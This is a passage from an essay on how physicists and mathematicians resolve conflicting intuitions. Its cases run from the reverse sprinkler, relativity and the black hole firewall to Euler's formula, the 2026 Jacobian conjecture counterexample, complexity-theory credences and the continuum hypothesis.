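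They had tested only S-shaped arms. In July 2026, Jesse Smith and colleagues, including three members of the earlier team, published a follow-up in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* with seven unusual designs. They chose shapes for which rival theories predicted different results, as Live Science's *'Feynman and followers, you guys are off'* describes. According to one theory, which goes back to the physicist Ernst Mach, the sprinkler turns to balance the total angular momentum of the water in its arms. Arms that spiralled several times gave the water much more angular momentum but made little difference to the rotation. Another theory, associated with Feynman, attributes the rotation to forces near the outer openings. If so, bending the ends the other way should have reversed the rotation, but it did not.

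Colorado School of Mines reports in *Mines researcher helps put “silly sprinklers” in reverse* that the jets in the hub accounted for the torque in every design. In the conference abstract *Twisting arms to understand the Feynman sprinkler*, Smith and colleagues also reject explanations based on vortices or on interaction between the jets.

Physicists who expected the sprinkler to turn towards the incoming water were right, but many had the wrong reason. The pressure at the opening, though real, doesn't explain why the rotation continues. Those who expected no rotation were nearly right, since the motion is so slow that ordinary friction can stop it. Jenkins's explanation based on viscosity looks incomplete, because Wang and colleagues found no definite rotation in their slowest flows, where viscosity matters most. Anyone who expected the sprinkler to turn steadily in the same direction as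 an ordinary one was wrong.

These conclusions hold for the conditions the team has tested. The 2024 experiments covered Reynolds numbers, which compare a fluid's inertia with its viscosity, from 25 to 400. The researchers are building simulations to see whether the explanation holds more widely. In *Experiments provide new insights into the reverse sprinkler problem*, a Physics World article, Duke University engineer Earl Dowell said the experiments seemed competent but the theories were highly simplified. He thought an expert in fluid mechanics would use established computational models instead.

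### Thought experiments with opposite results

The Princeton physicists were doing thought experiments, imagining a situation and working out what would happen. *Thought Experiment Anti-Thought Experiment Pairs*, by the philosopher of science John Norton, collects pairs of equally persuasive thought experiments that give opposite results.

In one pair, the question is whether an infinitely large helicopter rotor would produce lift while standing still. Suppose a rotor pushes a mass m of air downwards each second at speed v, which gives a lift of mv. Doubling its radius quadruples the area it sweeps. If the rotor also turns half as fast, it moves 2m of air each second at speed v/2, and the lift is

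2m × v/2 = mv

Doubling the rotor's size and halving its speed leaves the lift unchanged, so repeating this leads toward an infinite rotor that doesn't turn but still produces a lift of mv. But a finite rotor that doesn't turn produces no lift, and doubling its size doesn't change that, so an infinite one should produce none either.

Both arguments assume that an infinite rotor must behave as a series of ever larger finite rotors does. Since one series gives a lift of mv and the other gives zero, that assumption cannot be trusted. Norton concludes that thought experiments are simply vivid arguments, because otherwise we would have no way to choose between two that disagree. A researcher with a persuasive thought experiment should therefore write out its premises and check them as with any other argument.

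Norton's other example is a spinning disk. According to special relativity, an object that moves past an observer is shorter along its direction of motion. Einstein imagined people on the disk measuring it with short rods. Only the rods laid along the rim shrink, so more of them fit round it, and the measured circumference is greater than π times the diameter. Joseph Petzold pictured the disk as a set of rings that shrink as they spin, which makes the circumference less than π times the diameter. Vladimir Varićak imagined copying marks from the disk onto a sheet of paper that wasn't spinning, and got a circumference of exactly π times the diameter.

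Norton says that at most one thought experiment in a conflicting pair can be right. This seems too strict for Einstein's and Varićak's, because rods that travel with the disk and marks on a stationary sheet measure different things, so both results can be correct. Petzold's result is wrong, because a ring that keeps its diameter has to stretch, not shrink. Writing out the premises can therefore show that one conflict is only apparent and that another comes from a mistake.

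Thought alone would not have settled the dispute over which way a sprinkler turns when it sucks in water. Careful reasoning showed that two opposing effects would cancel in an ideal fluid. In real water, the direction depended on a small remainder, and physicists had to measure the flow to find its source. When two intuitions each point to a real effect, researchers should try to estimate the size of both effects before arguing about which is stronger.

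### Einstein and simultaneity

In 1905, physicists had reasons to trust two principles that seemed to contradict each other. According to the principle of relativity, the laws of physics are the same for everyone moving at a constant velocity. For example, moving a magnet towards a wire loop produces the same current as moving the loop towards the magnet, although the theory of the time explained the two cases differently. Experimenters had also failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. The other principle was that light travels through empty space at a fixed speed, c, no matter how its source is moving.

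Suppose a train passes a platform at half the speed of light (0.5c), and a lamp at the back sends a flash towards the front. People on the platform measure the flash moving at c. The passengers are moving in the same direction as the flash, so it seems obvious that they should measure only 0.5c. But if the laws of physics are the same for them, they should also measure c.

Einstein (1905), in *On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies*, called the two principles "only apparently irreconcilable". He asked how anyone can tell whether two distant events happen at the same time, and proposed putting a clock at each place and sending light from one to the other and back. The clocks agree if, by their readings, the light takes the same time in each direction.

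Einstein then considered a moving rod with a clock at each end, both set to match the clocks of people at rest. Suppose these people measure the rod as one light-second long (the distance light travels in a second) and see it move at 0.5c. Light sent from the back gains on the front at 0.5c, so it takes 1 / 0.5 = 2 seconds to get there. On the way back, the light and the rear of the rod approach each other at 1.5c, so the return takes 1 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67 seconds. People who travel with the rod must find that light has the same speed both ways, so they conclude from these unequal times that the clocks disagree, while people at rest say that the clocks agree. Einstein concluded that neither group is mistaken, because whether two distant events are simultaneous depends on who is measuring.

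#### How the speeds combine

Giving up absolute simultaneity changes how speeds add. On a train moving at 0.5c, a passenger throws a ball forwards at 0.5c relative to the train. As measured on the train, the ball takes 2 seconds to reach a clock one light-second further along. On the old view, the train also moves one light-second in those 2 seconds, so the ball travels 2 light-seconds past the platform in 2 seconds, which is the speed of light.

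But for people on the platform, clocks that agree on the train do not agree with each other. The clock further forward is behind by v × d / c², where v is the train's speed and d is the distance between the clocks on the train. Here that is 0.5 seconds. When the ball arrives and the forward clock shows 2 seconds, the clock where the ball started already shows 2.5. The ball's speed past the platform, as a fraction of c, is therefore

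(1 + 0.5 × 2) / (2 + 0.5 × 1) = 2 / 2.5 = 0.8

Einstein's equations also multiply the distance and the time by a further factor, but it is the same for both and cancels.

The flash of light reaches the forward clock after 1 second on the train, so its speed past the platform is

(1 + 0.5 × 1) / (1 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.5 / 1.5 = 1

Light travels at c for both groups. Without the correction for simultaneity, the bottom line would be 1 and the flash would pass the platform at 1.5c. In general, speeds u and v in the same direction combine to

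(u + v) / (1 + uv/c²)

At everyday speeds, the correction is tiny, which is why simple addition had seemed obviously right. If someone on a train moving at 30 metres per second throws a ball forwards at 30 metres per second, simple addition is wrong by about one part in 100 trillion.

Einstein dissolved the conflict by concluding that another strong intuition, absolute simultaneity, was false. Physicists could then keep both principles. People who want to dissolve a conflict should therefore look for a third belief that makes the two intuitions seem incompatible, and ask how well anyone has tested it.

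Einstein recalled that once he saw that time could not be defined absolutely, he finished special relativity in five weeks. This comes from notes on a lecture he gave in Kyoto in 1922, and the editors of the Einstein Papers Project caution that the notes are an indirect source.

#### Kuhn on learning from imagined cases

Einstein learned something about the world by thinking about clocks, without any new data. Kuhn tried to explain how this is possible in *A Function for Thought Experiments* (1964). *Motivating the History of the Philosophy of Thought Experiments* (Stuart and Fehige, 2021) ranks it as the most important paper on the subject between Mach's work and the 1980s.

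Kuhn starts with the psychologist Jean Piaget, who showed children two moving toy cars and asked which was faster. Children sometimes chose the car that arrived first and sometimes the one that visibly moved more quickly. These two criteria usually give the same answer, like the two senses of "going round" in James's squirrel story, so the children had no trouble until Piaget showed them a case where one car arrived first and the other visibly moved more quickly.

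Kuhn thinks Galileo did the same for adults. In Galileo's example, one ball falls straight down and another rolls down a long, gentle ramp from the same height. The falling ball seems faster because it lands first. But near the bottom of the ramp, the rolling ball covers a distance equal to the whole drop in less time than the falling ball took. People who had used "faster" for both speed over the whole journey and speed at a given moment had to separate the two ideas.

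On Kuhn's account, the old concept of speed was consistent and would have worked in a world where the two signs of speed always agreed. A thought experiment can show people that our world is different by making them combine facts they already know, so they learn about the world and their concepts at the same time.

In developing special relativity, Einstein relied on what physicists already knew about magnets, light and the failed search for the ether. He started from two principles, the principle of relativity and the constancy of the speed of light. By reasoning, he could show that they were compatible and work out what they implied, but he needed experiments to show that they were true. The evidence comes from earlier experiments and from the many that have since confirmed his predictions. Researchers in a young field have fewer established results to use in thought experiments.

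### The black hole firewall

In the 1970s, Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes slowly give off radiation and evaporate. If the radiation carries no trace of what fell in, that information is lost, which contradicts quantum theory. Some physicists tried to dissolve this conflict with an idea called black hole complementarity. On this view, an observer who stays outside sees the information come out from near the horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can escape, while an observer who falls in notices nothing unusual there. The two accounts seem incompatible, but no single observer could find a contradiction.

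Almheiri, Marolf and colleagues (2012), in *Black Holes*, argued that this dissolution fails. They showed that three widely held principles cannot all be true:

- **Information survives.** The radiation, taken as a whole, contains all the information about what fell in.
- **Physics is ordinary outside.** Existing theories work well everywhere except extremely close to the horizon.
- **The horizon is uneventful.** Someone who falls through it notices nothing special.

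Their argument depends on entanglement, a quantum link in which two systems together can be in a completely definite state even though neither is on its own. A system fully entangled with one other system cannot also be fully entangled with a third.

Once a black hole has given off more than half of its radiation, each new bit of radiation must be entangled with the earlier radiation if information survives. If the horizon is uneventful, the same bit must also be fully entangled with a partner just inside the horizon. If ordinary physics holds outside the black hole, the radiation near the horizon is the same radiation that later arrives far away, so each new bit would need to be fully entangled with two partners.

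Entropy makes the contradiction exact. Here a system's entropy, S, measures how far it is from having a definite state of its own. Call the early radiation A, the new radiation B and its partner inside C. Quantum theory requires any three separate systems to satisfy

S(AB) + S(BC) ≥ S(B) + S(ABC)

Suppose A has an entropy of 100 bits and B has 1 bit. If B is fully entangled with A, the two together have less entropy than A alone, so S(AB) = 99. If B is also fully entangled with C, then S(BC) = 0, and adding B and C to A leaves the entropy unchanged, so S(ABC) = 100. The rule then requires 99 + 0 to be at least 1 + 100, which is false.

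Almheiri and colleagues thought the most conservative response was to give up the assumption that nothing unusual happens at the horizon. If B and C are not entangled, there are high-energy particles at the horizon, and anyone who falls in burns up. They called this a firewall.

#### What each proposal gives up

Bousso (2012), in *Complementarity Is Not Enough*, agreed that complementarity could not reconcile the principles. He argued that an observer can examine the new radiation near the horizon while there is still time to turn back, so the same radiation has to fit both accounts. Nomura, Varela and Weinberg (2012) rejected this argument in *Complementarity Endures*. They maintained that the principles are compatible once one carefully considers how an observer's classical world arises from quantum mechanics.

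Most proposals give up one of the three principles or an assumption behind the argument:

| Proposal | What it gives up | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Information is lost | Survival of information | It conflicts with standard quantum theory |
| Firewall | The uneventful horizon | Nobody has a theory of how it forms |
| New long-range physics | Ordinary physics outside | The effects would have to be large and complicated |
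| A different description for each observer | A single account of the region outside | Observers who fall in at slightly different times could compare results |
| The interior is part of the early radiation | The assumption that they are separate systems | Nobody has shown how this works in a realistic black hole |
| Nobody could do the measurement in time | The assumption that an observer could check both links | Almheiri and colleagues describe a version without this time limit |

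Identifying the interior with the early radiation resembles Einstein's solution. The new radiation would not need two partners, because its partner inside the horizon would be the early radiation under another description. The entropy rule would not apply either, because it requires three separate systems. Physicists could then keep all three principles and give up only the assumption, which had seemed too obvious to state, that the interior and the early radiation are separate systems.

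This idea has become more precise since 2012. *Closed Universe, Quantum Entanglement and Observers* (2026) explains how physicists can now calculate the entropy of the radiation. Once the black hole is old enough, the calculation counts part of the interior, called an island, as part of the radiation. But *Smooth horizons from topology change in canonical quantum gravity* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) points out that these calculations don't show what happens when an observer makes one measurement on the radiation, falls in and makes another. Einstein, by contrast, could say exactly how people should set their clocks and what they would then measure. Chandrasekaran offers a mechanism for the black hole case, but only in a simplified model of gravity, and presents it as a proof of concept.

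#### Where the dispute stands

Chandrasekaran writes that nobody yet has a principled resolution in the setting of the original argument. Researchers continue to propose new resolutions, such as *An Algebraic Resolution of the Firewall Paradox* (2026), and new versions of the problem. Walleghem (2026), in *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality*, strengthens the paradox by combining it with Wigner's friend, a puzzle about one observer observing another.

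Physicists do not even agree on the first principle. In the *Big Mysteries Survey* (2026), 54.2% of 1,675 respondents thought that information survives, and 18.8% thought it is lost. Only 30.5% of respondents thought it comes out in the radiation, as the firewall argument assumes, while another 23.7% thought it stays in a remnant that the black hole leaves behind. The *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (2025) found similar support for survival (53%) and noted that this is at odds with the common claim among specialists that the question is settled.

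By thought alone, physicists have shown that a popular way of dissolving the conflict was inadequate and made clear what they would have to give up. They have not shown which principle is false, because each one rests on evidence from places very unlike the horizon of an old black hole. A complete theory of quantum gravity might decide the matter, but observation is unlikely to. A black hole as heavy as the Sun would take vastly longer than the present age of the universe to become old enough for the argument to apply. Almheiri and colleagues add that a firewall need not be visible from outside, and anyone who fell in could not report what they found.

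## How mathematicians have resolved conflicts between intuitions

Mathematicians have an advantage over physicists who argue about black holes, because nearly everyone accepts a mathematical claim once somebody proves it. But a proof settles only the claim as stated, which may not be quite the claim people had in mind. Mathematicians also have strong opposing intuitions about claims that nobody has proved, and at least one famous claim cannot be proved or refuted from the usual axioms.

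### Euler's formula and the hollow cube

In *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), the philosopher Imre Lakatos asks what mathematicians do when a convincing proof meets a convincing counterexample. He wrote most of the book as an argument among imaginary students and put the real history in the footnotes. They argue about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. Leonhard Euler noticed in 1750 that if a polyhedron has V corners, E edges and F faces, then

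V − E + F = 2

A cube, for example, has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, so V − E + F = 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Augustin-Louis Cauchy later offered a proof. If we imagine that the cube's surface is made of rubber, cut off one face and stretch the rest out flat, V − E + F should now be 1. We then draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. Next, we remove triangles one at a time from the outside. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or one corner, two edges and one face, which also leaves the total unchanged. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, and putting back the missing face makes 2.

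Now take a solid cube with a smaller cubic cavity inside it. It has twice as many corners, edges and faces as an ordinary cube, so

16 − 24 + 12 = 4

The proof seems to cover every polyhedron, and the hollow cube seems to be one. Lakatos's students respond to the conflict in several ways.

One response to a counterexample is to exclude it, which Lakatos calls monster-barring. A defender of the formula can define a polyhedron as a surface rather than a solid, so that the hollow cube counts as two polyhedra, each of which gives 2. But a square picture frame has only one surface, and it gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. The defender then needs another definition, and the only reason for each new one is that it saves the formula.

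A more honest response is to restrict the claim, for instance to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. The restricted claim is true but too narrow. An L-shaped block isn't convex, yet it satisfies the formula, since 12 − 18 + 8 = 2. The restriction also doesn't explain why the block satisfies the formula and the picture frame doesn't.

Lakatos prefers to go through the proof and look for the step that fails. If someone cuts a face off the outside of the hollow cube, the inner surface is still closed, and nobody can stretch it flat. The picture frame fails at the same step, because its tunnel remains. Cauchy's proof had assumed that any polyhedron lies flat once it has lost a face. With that assumption in the open, mathematicians could work out what happens without it. For a single closed surface with g tunnels through it, and no holes in its individual faces,

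V − E + F = 2 − 2g

The picture frame has one tunnel, so V − E + F is 0. The hollow cube has two surfaces without tunnels, each contributing 2, so its total is 4. The intuition behind the formula was right about surfaces like a cube's, and the hollow cube was a legitimate solid, as intuition suggested. The two intuitions conflicted only under the hidden assumption that every solid has a single surface without tunnels. Finding that assumption allowed mathematicians to keep both intuitions, while monster-barring would have rejected one to save the other.

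Resolving a conflict can take a long time. Lakatos also discusses a theorem, published by Cauchy in 1821, that a convergent sum of infinitely many continuous functions is always continuous. Joseph Fourier had already added up smooth waves to make functions that jump. In 1826 Niels Henrik Abel pointed out such an exception and restricted himself to a safer class of series. Mathematicians did not identify the hidden assumption, that the sum converges at a similar rate everywhere, until Philipp Seidel analysed the proof in 1847. Some historians think that Cauchy meant something stronger by convergence than his readers did, in which case his theorem was correct and part of the conflict was verbal.

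### Intuition before and after rigour

In *There's more to mathematics than rigour and proofs*, the Fields medalist Terence Tao describes how mathematicians' intuitions change. Students first learn mathematics informally, from examples and pictures. They then learn to prove everything carefully, and many stop trusting their intuition because it has misled them. Tao thinks they should return to reasoning intuitively, but be able to turn their intuitions into proofs when they need to. He thinks mathematicians should use rigour to remove bad intuitions and sharpen good ones.

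Tao's third stage meets the conditions for reliable expert intuition because every attempted proof gives feedback. A mathematician who has never turned a hunch into a proof may feel as confident as one who has done it hundreds of times.

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston lists many ways to think about a derivative, including the slope of a tangent, a speed, and what a graph looks like under a powerful microscope. The differences start to vanish when people write down formal definitions, but each picture suggests different questions. Two mathematicians can therefore accept the same theorems and still have conflicting hunches about what to try next.

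Early in his career Thurston proved many theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. Other mathematicians soon began to leave the subject, and some advised students to avoid it because he was "cleaning it out". Thurston did not think the subject was exhausted. He concluded that he had given people results without his way of thinking, and in later work he put more effort into sharing it. He thought the computer proof of the four-colour theorem was controversial for a similar reason, because people mostly believed the theorem but still wanted to understand why it was true.

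### A counterexample that looked like a miracle

The Jacobian conjecture shows how much a correct answer can leave unexplained. It concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomial formulas to turn a list of complex numbers into another list of the same length. Suppose such a map is reversible near every point, so that two different inputs that are close together never give the same output. The conjecture, made in 1939, was that the map must then be reversible everywhere.

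For functions in general, this is false. The complex exponential function is reversible near every point but repeats its values at regular intervals. Anyone who believed the conjecture had to think that polynomials are too rigid to behave like this. With one variable they are. In 2026, mathematicians learned that with three variables they are not, from a counterexample found with the AI model Fable. Writing u for 1 + xy, it sends (x, y, z) to three numbers:

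- u³z + uy²(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone can check that the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it is not reversible as a whole. It is still reversible near every point, because its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches tiny volumes, is −2 everywhere.

Tao wrote *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog, What's new, to understand how the counterexample was possible. The map has degree 7, so its Jacobian determinant could have degree up to 3 × 6 = 18. A polynomial of that degree in three variables has 1,330 coefficients, and all except the constant have to be zero, which gives 1,329 equations (Tao's post gives 1,299, but his formula comes to 1,329). The map's three polynomials have only 120 coefficients each, or 360 in total, to adjust. On this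 count, a solution looks like a miracle, and Tao thought that a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find it.

#### Where the miracle comes from

Most of the explanation comes from factoring cubic polynomials. Multiply a linear polynomial L by a quadratic Q, and the product is a cubic. Going backwards is ambiguous, because a cubic with three different roots splits into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways:

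t³ − 6t² + 11t − 6 = (t − 1)(t² − 5t + 6) = (t − 2)(t² − 4t + 3) = (t − 3)(t² − 3t + 2)

But suppose we know that L is close to t − 1. If the cubic changes slightly, so that its roots become 1.01, 2.02 and 2.99, then the root of L must be 1.01. Multiplication is therefore reversible near any pair in which L and Q have no root in common, but three different pairs can give the same cubic, and a counterexample needs both of these properties.

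Tao then has to turn this into a map from ordinary three-dimensional space to itself. A pair (L, Q) has five coefficients. One difficulty is that doubling L and halving Q leaves the product unchanged. He removes this freedom by requiring the resultant, a quantity that is zero exactly when L and Q share a root, to equal 1. He also fixes one coefficient of the cubic. If L has coefficients a and b, and Q has c, d and e, the two conditions are

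a²e − abd + cb² = 1

ad + bc = 1

The values of a, b, c, d and e that satisfy both conditions form a three-dimensional shape. The counterexample works only if polynomial formulas can match this shape exactly with ordinary three-dimensional space, which is impossible for most shapes defined by such equations. When a isn't zero, a, b and c determine d and e. When a is zero, the conditions become cb² = 1 and bc = 1, so b and c must both be 1, while d and e can take any value. The part of the shape at a = 0 is therefore a plane, like the part at any other value of a, and Tao finds polynomial coordinates that join all these planes smoothly.

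Tao could have sliced the space of cubics in other ways. Up to symmetry, there are three kinds of slice, and the match occurs for only one. He can verify this by calculation but writes that he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it. His account therefore replaces more than a thousand apparent coincidences with one or two.

The original count made the map look impossible because it treated the equations as unrelated. The factoring argument shows that a single geometric fact makes all of them true. Like Cauchy's assumption about polyhedra, the assumption that the equations were unrelated was easy to miss until a counterexample exposed it. When a result seems to require too many coincidences, a researcher should ask whether they might have a common cause. The conjecture is still open for two variables, so the intuition that polynomials are rigid may still be right in that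 case.

### Credences for open problems

Mathematicians seldom say how confident they are in a conjecture, which makes it hard to learn from their mistakes. In 2018, however, the computer scientist Ryan Williams circulated *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity*, which gives his credences for major open problems about how much time and memory computations need.

The best known of these questions is whether P equals NP. P contains the problems that computers can solve quickly, in a number of steps bounded by a power of the input's size. NP contains the problems whose solutions computers can check quickly. One problem in NP is 3-SAT: given n statements and a list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false or C is true", can each statement be made true or false so that every condition holds? Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would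 give fast algorithms for every problem in NP.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP, is that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is, roughly, that no algorithm does much better than 2ⁿ steps when each condition can involve more than three variables.

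Williams's list appears in a Japanese article by a fellow specialist, Seto, in *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*. Three of its claims have since turned out to be false:

| Claim | Williams's credence | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | 80% | Open |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 70% | False |
| Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis | 25% | False |
| L ≠ RL (random choices help computers that have very little memory) | 5% | False |

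#### Fortnow's objection

Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, thought Williams gave surprising results far too much probability. In *NP is Hard* (2018), on the blog Computational Complexity, he wrote that a 20% chance of P = NP was nearly 20 percentage points too high. He also found it hard to understand Williams's 80% for NEXP = coNEXP, an equality that would mean every easily described logical truth of a certain kind has a short proof.

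Fortnow argued that people who cite past surprises pick a few results and ignore the many theorems that turned out as expected. He compared them to someone who expects to win the lottery because other people have won it. He added that the field's big surprises had all come early, with none since the early 1990s.

Then on 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a proof that a computer had checked. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), also by Fortnow, gives the algorithm's running time as roughly

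2^(n log log n / √log n)

multiplied by an unstated constant in the exponent. As n grows, log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed c. The strong version fails as well, because it implies the ordinary one. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, also computer-checked.

Because the two hypotheses were refuted together, they count as a single test of Williams's judgment. He had given a probability of 30% to what happened. Someone who was 90% sure of the ordinary hypothesis would have given that outcome 10%, so the result favours Williams over that person by a factor of 3. The result is less informative about his dispute with Fortnow, who had not mentioned the hypothesis, but it does weaken Fortnow's argument that the age of surprises was over.

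#### What the refutation implies about P and NP

Williams's figures also allow a stricter check. If P equals NP, the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, so his 30% for its failure had to include his 20% for P = NP. If he had then learned only that the hypothesis was false, his credence in P = NP should have become

0.20 / 0.30 = 67%

If Fortnow had given P = NP a credence of 1% and the hypothesis a 30% chance of failing, his credence in P = NP would have risen only to about 3%.

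A jump to 67% would be an overreaction, because everyone also saw the algorithm itself, which is only slightly faster than exponential. Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem and many others in NP. Finding such an algorithm is weak evidence that a fast one exists. The original figures produce the jump because they left only 10% for the case where the hypothesis is false but P and NP still differ. Williams had warned that his numbers were not rigorous and that their order mattered more than their exact values. Even rough credences are useful, though, because they let people find problems like this one.

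#### Beliefs that failed together

About two years earlier, Fortnow's co-blogger, William Gasarch, had written down his own beliefs without publishing them. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) compares them with what happened. Gasarch had believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis and two similar claims: that 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers on a list add up to zero, takes at least about n² steps, and that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network takes about n³. Anthropic obtained algorithms that take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps, respectively. Counting the unique games conjecture, which OpenAI proved, Gasarch gave himself one out of four.

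His notes had warned that he had less support for the other claims than for P ≠ NP. For P ≠ NP, he had two reasons besides his own opinion: many people had failed to find a fast algorithm, and such an algorithm would make every problem in NP easy. For the other claims he had mainly the failed attempts, and he wrote that he wished he had something like the second reason. Failed attempts are weak evidence that no algorithm exists if everyone tried similar methods.

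The score also exaggerates how bad the field's intuitions were. Fortnow noted in 2018 that finding one algorithm is enough to refute a claim that a problem is hard, but proving the claim requires ruling out infinitely many. False claims of hardness therefore tend to get settled sooner than true ones. Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given. The experts may have been right about many of the claims that remain open.

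Gasarch responds to the new algorithms by suggesting a weaker conjecture, that 3SUM takes at least about n^1.5 steps. He jokes that it will last until an AI finds an algorithm that takes n^1.499999. The new conjecture is easier to defend, but the refutation of the old one doesn't explain why 1.5 should be the right exponent. Lakatos would want to know which assumption about algorithms had failed.

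#### How the hardness intuition survives

Part of the conflict over 3-SAT is only apparent, because the experts' experience and the hypothesis concern inputs of very different sizes. For a million statements, log log n / √log n is about 0.97, so the exponent is still almost n. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the settings in OpenAI's paper that its algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

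People who thought 3-SAT was exponentially hard had formed that intuition from algorithms that run on real computers. Seto lists decades of improvements, in which the number of steps for one type of algorithm fell from 1.839ⁿ in 1979 to 1.328ⁿ in 2018. Every improved algorithm still had a multiple of n in the exponent. That record was good evidence about practical algorithms but much weaker evidence about inputs too large to fit in the universe. Someone can consistently accept the refutation and still expect the new algorithm to have no practical use.

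### Adopting a side in order to work on it

Seto believed that the strong hypothesis was false, though he admitted that he had no real grounds and just couldn't believe it. The more he studied the problem, the stronger the barrier seemed, but he obtained a research grant to try to refute the hypothesis. He turned out to be right, although one success is little evidence that his hunches are reliable.

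Williams also rejected the strong hypothesis. In his slides for *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, a talk from about 2014, he put the probability that it was true at around 1%. By 2018 his estimate was 25%. He had spent years trying and failing to refute it, and he describes how the failures led to other discoveries. He tried to solve the general problem by looking for triangles in a network, which didn't work but gave him a faster algorithm for a different problem that had been open. Another failed attempt led to a proof that a certain kind of circuit cannot compute everything in NEXP, which had been a notorious open question.

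In Peterman's interview *MIT Complexity Theorist*, Williams says that whether the hypothesis is true had become almost irrelevant to him. Believing it false made him discard methods he knew would fail and look for others. He recalls that Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose it, called it a hypothesis rather than a conjecture because he wanted people to think about it.

A researcher can therefore adopt a side as a working assumption without having much credence in it. A field may benefit if its members adopt different assumptions. But someone who has worked on an assumption for years may forget that they chose it because it was useful. Stating their credence in it separately, as Williams did, gives some protection against this.

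### Choosing the more elegant answer

When nobody has a proof, mathematicians often ask which answer would make the subject simpler. Barak (2012) recommends this in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*. He imagines the simplest world in which a conjecture is true and the simplest in which it is false, and asks which better fits what people already know.

Barak tried the method on the unique games conjecture, which says that even rough solutions to certain puzzles are hard to find. If it were true, a single algorithm would be the best possible for a large family of problems, which he found beautiful. But other results had complicated that picture, and researchers had found it surprisingly difficult to construct puzzles on which the strongest known algorithm failed. He guessed that the conjecture was false, but OpenAI's proof in October 2026 showed that it is true.

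His reasoning was careful, and he said which discoveries would change his mind. But the weights he gave to elegance and to the missing hard puzzles were a matter of judgment, much like the weights in reflective equilibrium.

Elegance also misled some researchers about how closely a fast algorithm can approximate the shortest tour of a set of cities. In *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), Gasarch recalls that an algorithm from 1976 guaranteed a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. Some researchers thought 1.5 was the limit, partly because it is such a "pretty number", and others thought somebody would improve it. In 2020 three researchers lowered it by 1/10³⁶, which showed that 1.5 was not the limit. Nobody thinks the new figure is the limit either, and one of the three told Gasarch that he expects it to be another pretty number, 4/3.

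### The continuum hypothesis

Computer scientists at least expect that each of these questions has an answer. For the continuum hypothesis, mathematicians disagree even about that.

Georg Cantor showed in the nineteenth century that some infinite sets are larger than others. There are more real numbers than whole numbers, because any attempt to pair them off leaves some real numbers unpaired. The continuum hypothesis is that no set has a size between these two. If the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, they can neither refute the hypothesis, as Kurt Gödel showed in 1938, nor prove it, as Paul Cohen showed in 1963. Any answer must therefore come from outside those axioms.

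Joel David Hamkins argues in *The Set-Theoretic Multiverse* (2012) that what mathematicians already know settles the question of the continuum hypothesis. Cohen's method of forcing starts from one universe of sets and builds a larger one in which chosen statements become true. Mathematicians can use it to extend any universe to one where the hypothesis holds, and extend that to one where it fails, and they know in great detail how this works. Hamkins thinks all these universes are equally real, so asking whether the hypothesis is simply true would be like asking whether parallel lines ever meet without saying which geometry one means.

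Mathematicians had usually hoped to find a new axiom that everyone would recognise as obviously true and that would settle the continuum hypothesis. Hamkins argues that this can no longer happen, because mathematicians have worked for decades both in universes where the hypothesis holds and in universes where it fails, and would not find an axiom obvious if it ruled out either kind.

In 1986, Chris Freiling argued that the continuum hypothesis is false. If it is true, the numbers between 0 and 1 can be put in an order where each has only countably many before it, meaning no more than there are whole numbers. Freiling's argument gives each number a list containing itself and all the numbers before it in this order. It then imagines throwing two darts at the interval, the first hitting x and the second hitting y. A random dart will almost certainly miss every number on a countable list, so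 y is almost certainly not on x's list. The order of the throws shouldn't matter, so x is almost certainly not on y's list either. But this contradicts how the lists were made, because whichever number comes first in the order must be on the other's list.

Many mathematicians rejected Freiling's argument. Saying that the order of the throws doesn't matter assumes that the event "y is on x's list" has a well-defined probability, and under the continuum hypothesis it doesn't have one. As Hamkins would expect, people who had worked with events that lack a well-defined probability did not find Freiling's principle obvious.

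W. Hugh Woodin, by contrast, believes that the continuum hypothesis is either true or false and that mathematicians can find out which. Around 2001 he argued for axioms that make it false, but he later came to favour an axiom called V = Ultimate L, which makes it true. Others still argue that it is false. In 2021 David Asperó and Ralf Schindler proved that one well-known axiom implies another from Woodin's earlier work. Researchers had proposed the two axioms for different reasons, and both make the hypothesis false, so some set theorists took the connection as evidence against it. An opponent can reply that both axioms may be false even though one implies the other.

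Woodin's change of mind can support either side. He may have been following the evidence, as a scientist would. But if a leading expert can build a strong case for each answer in turn, there may be no single fact to find.

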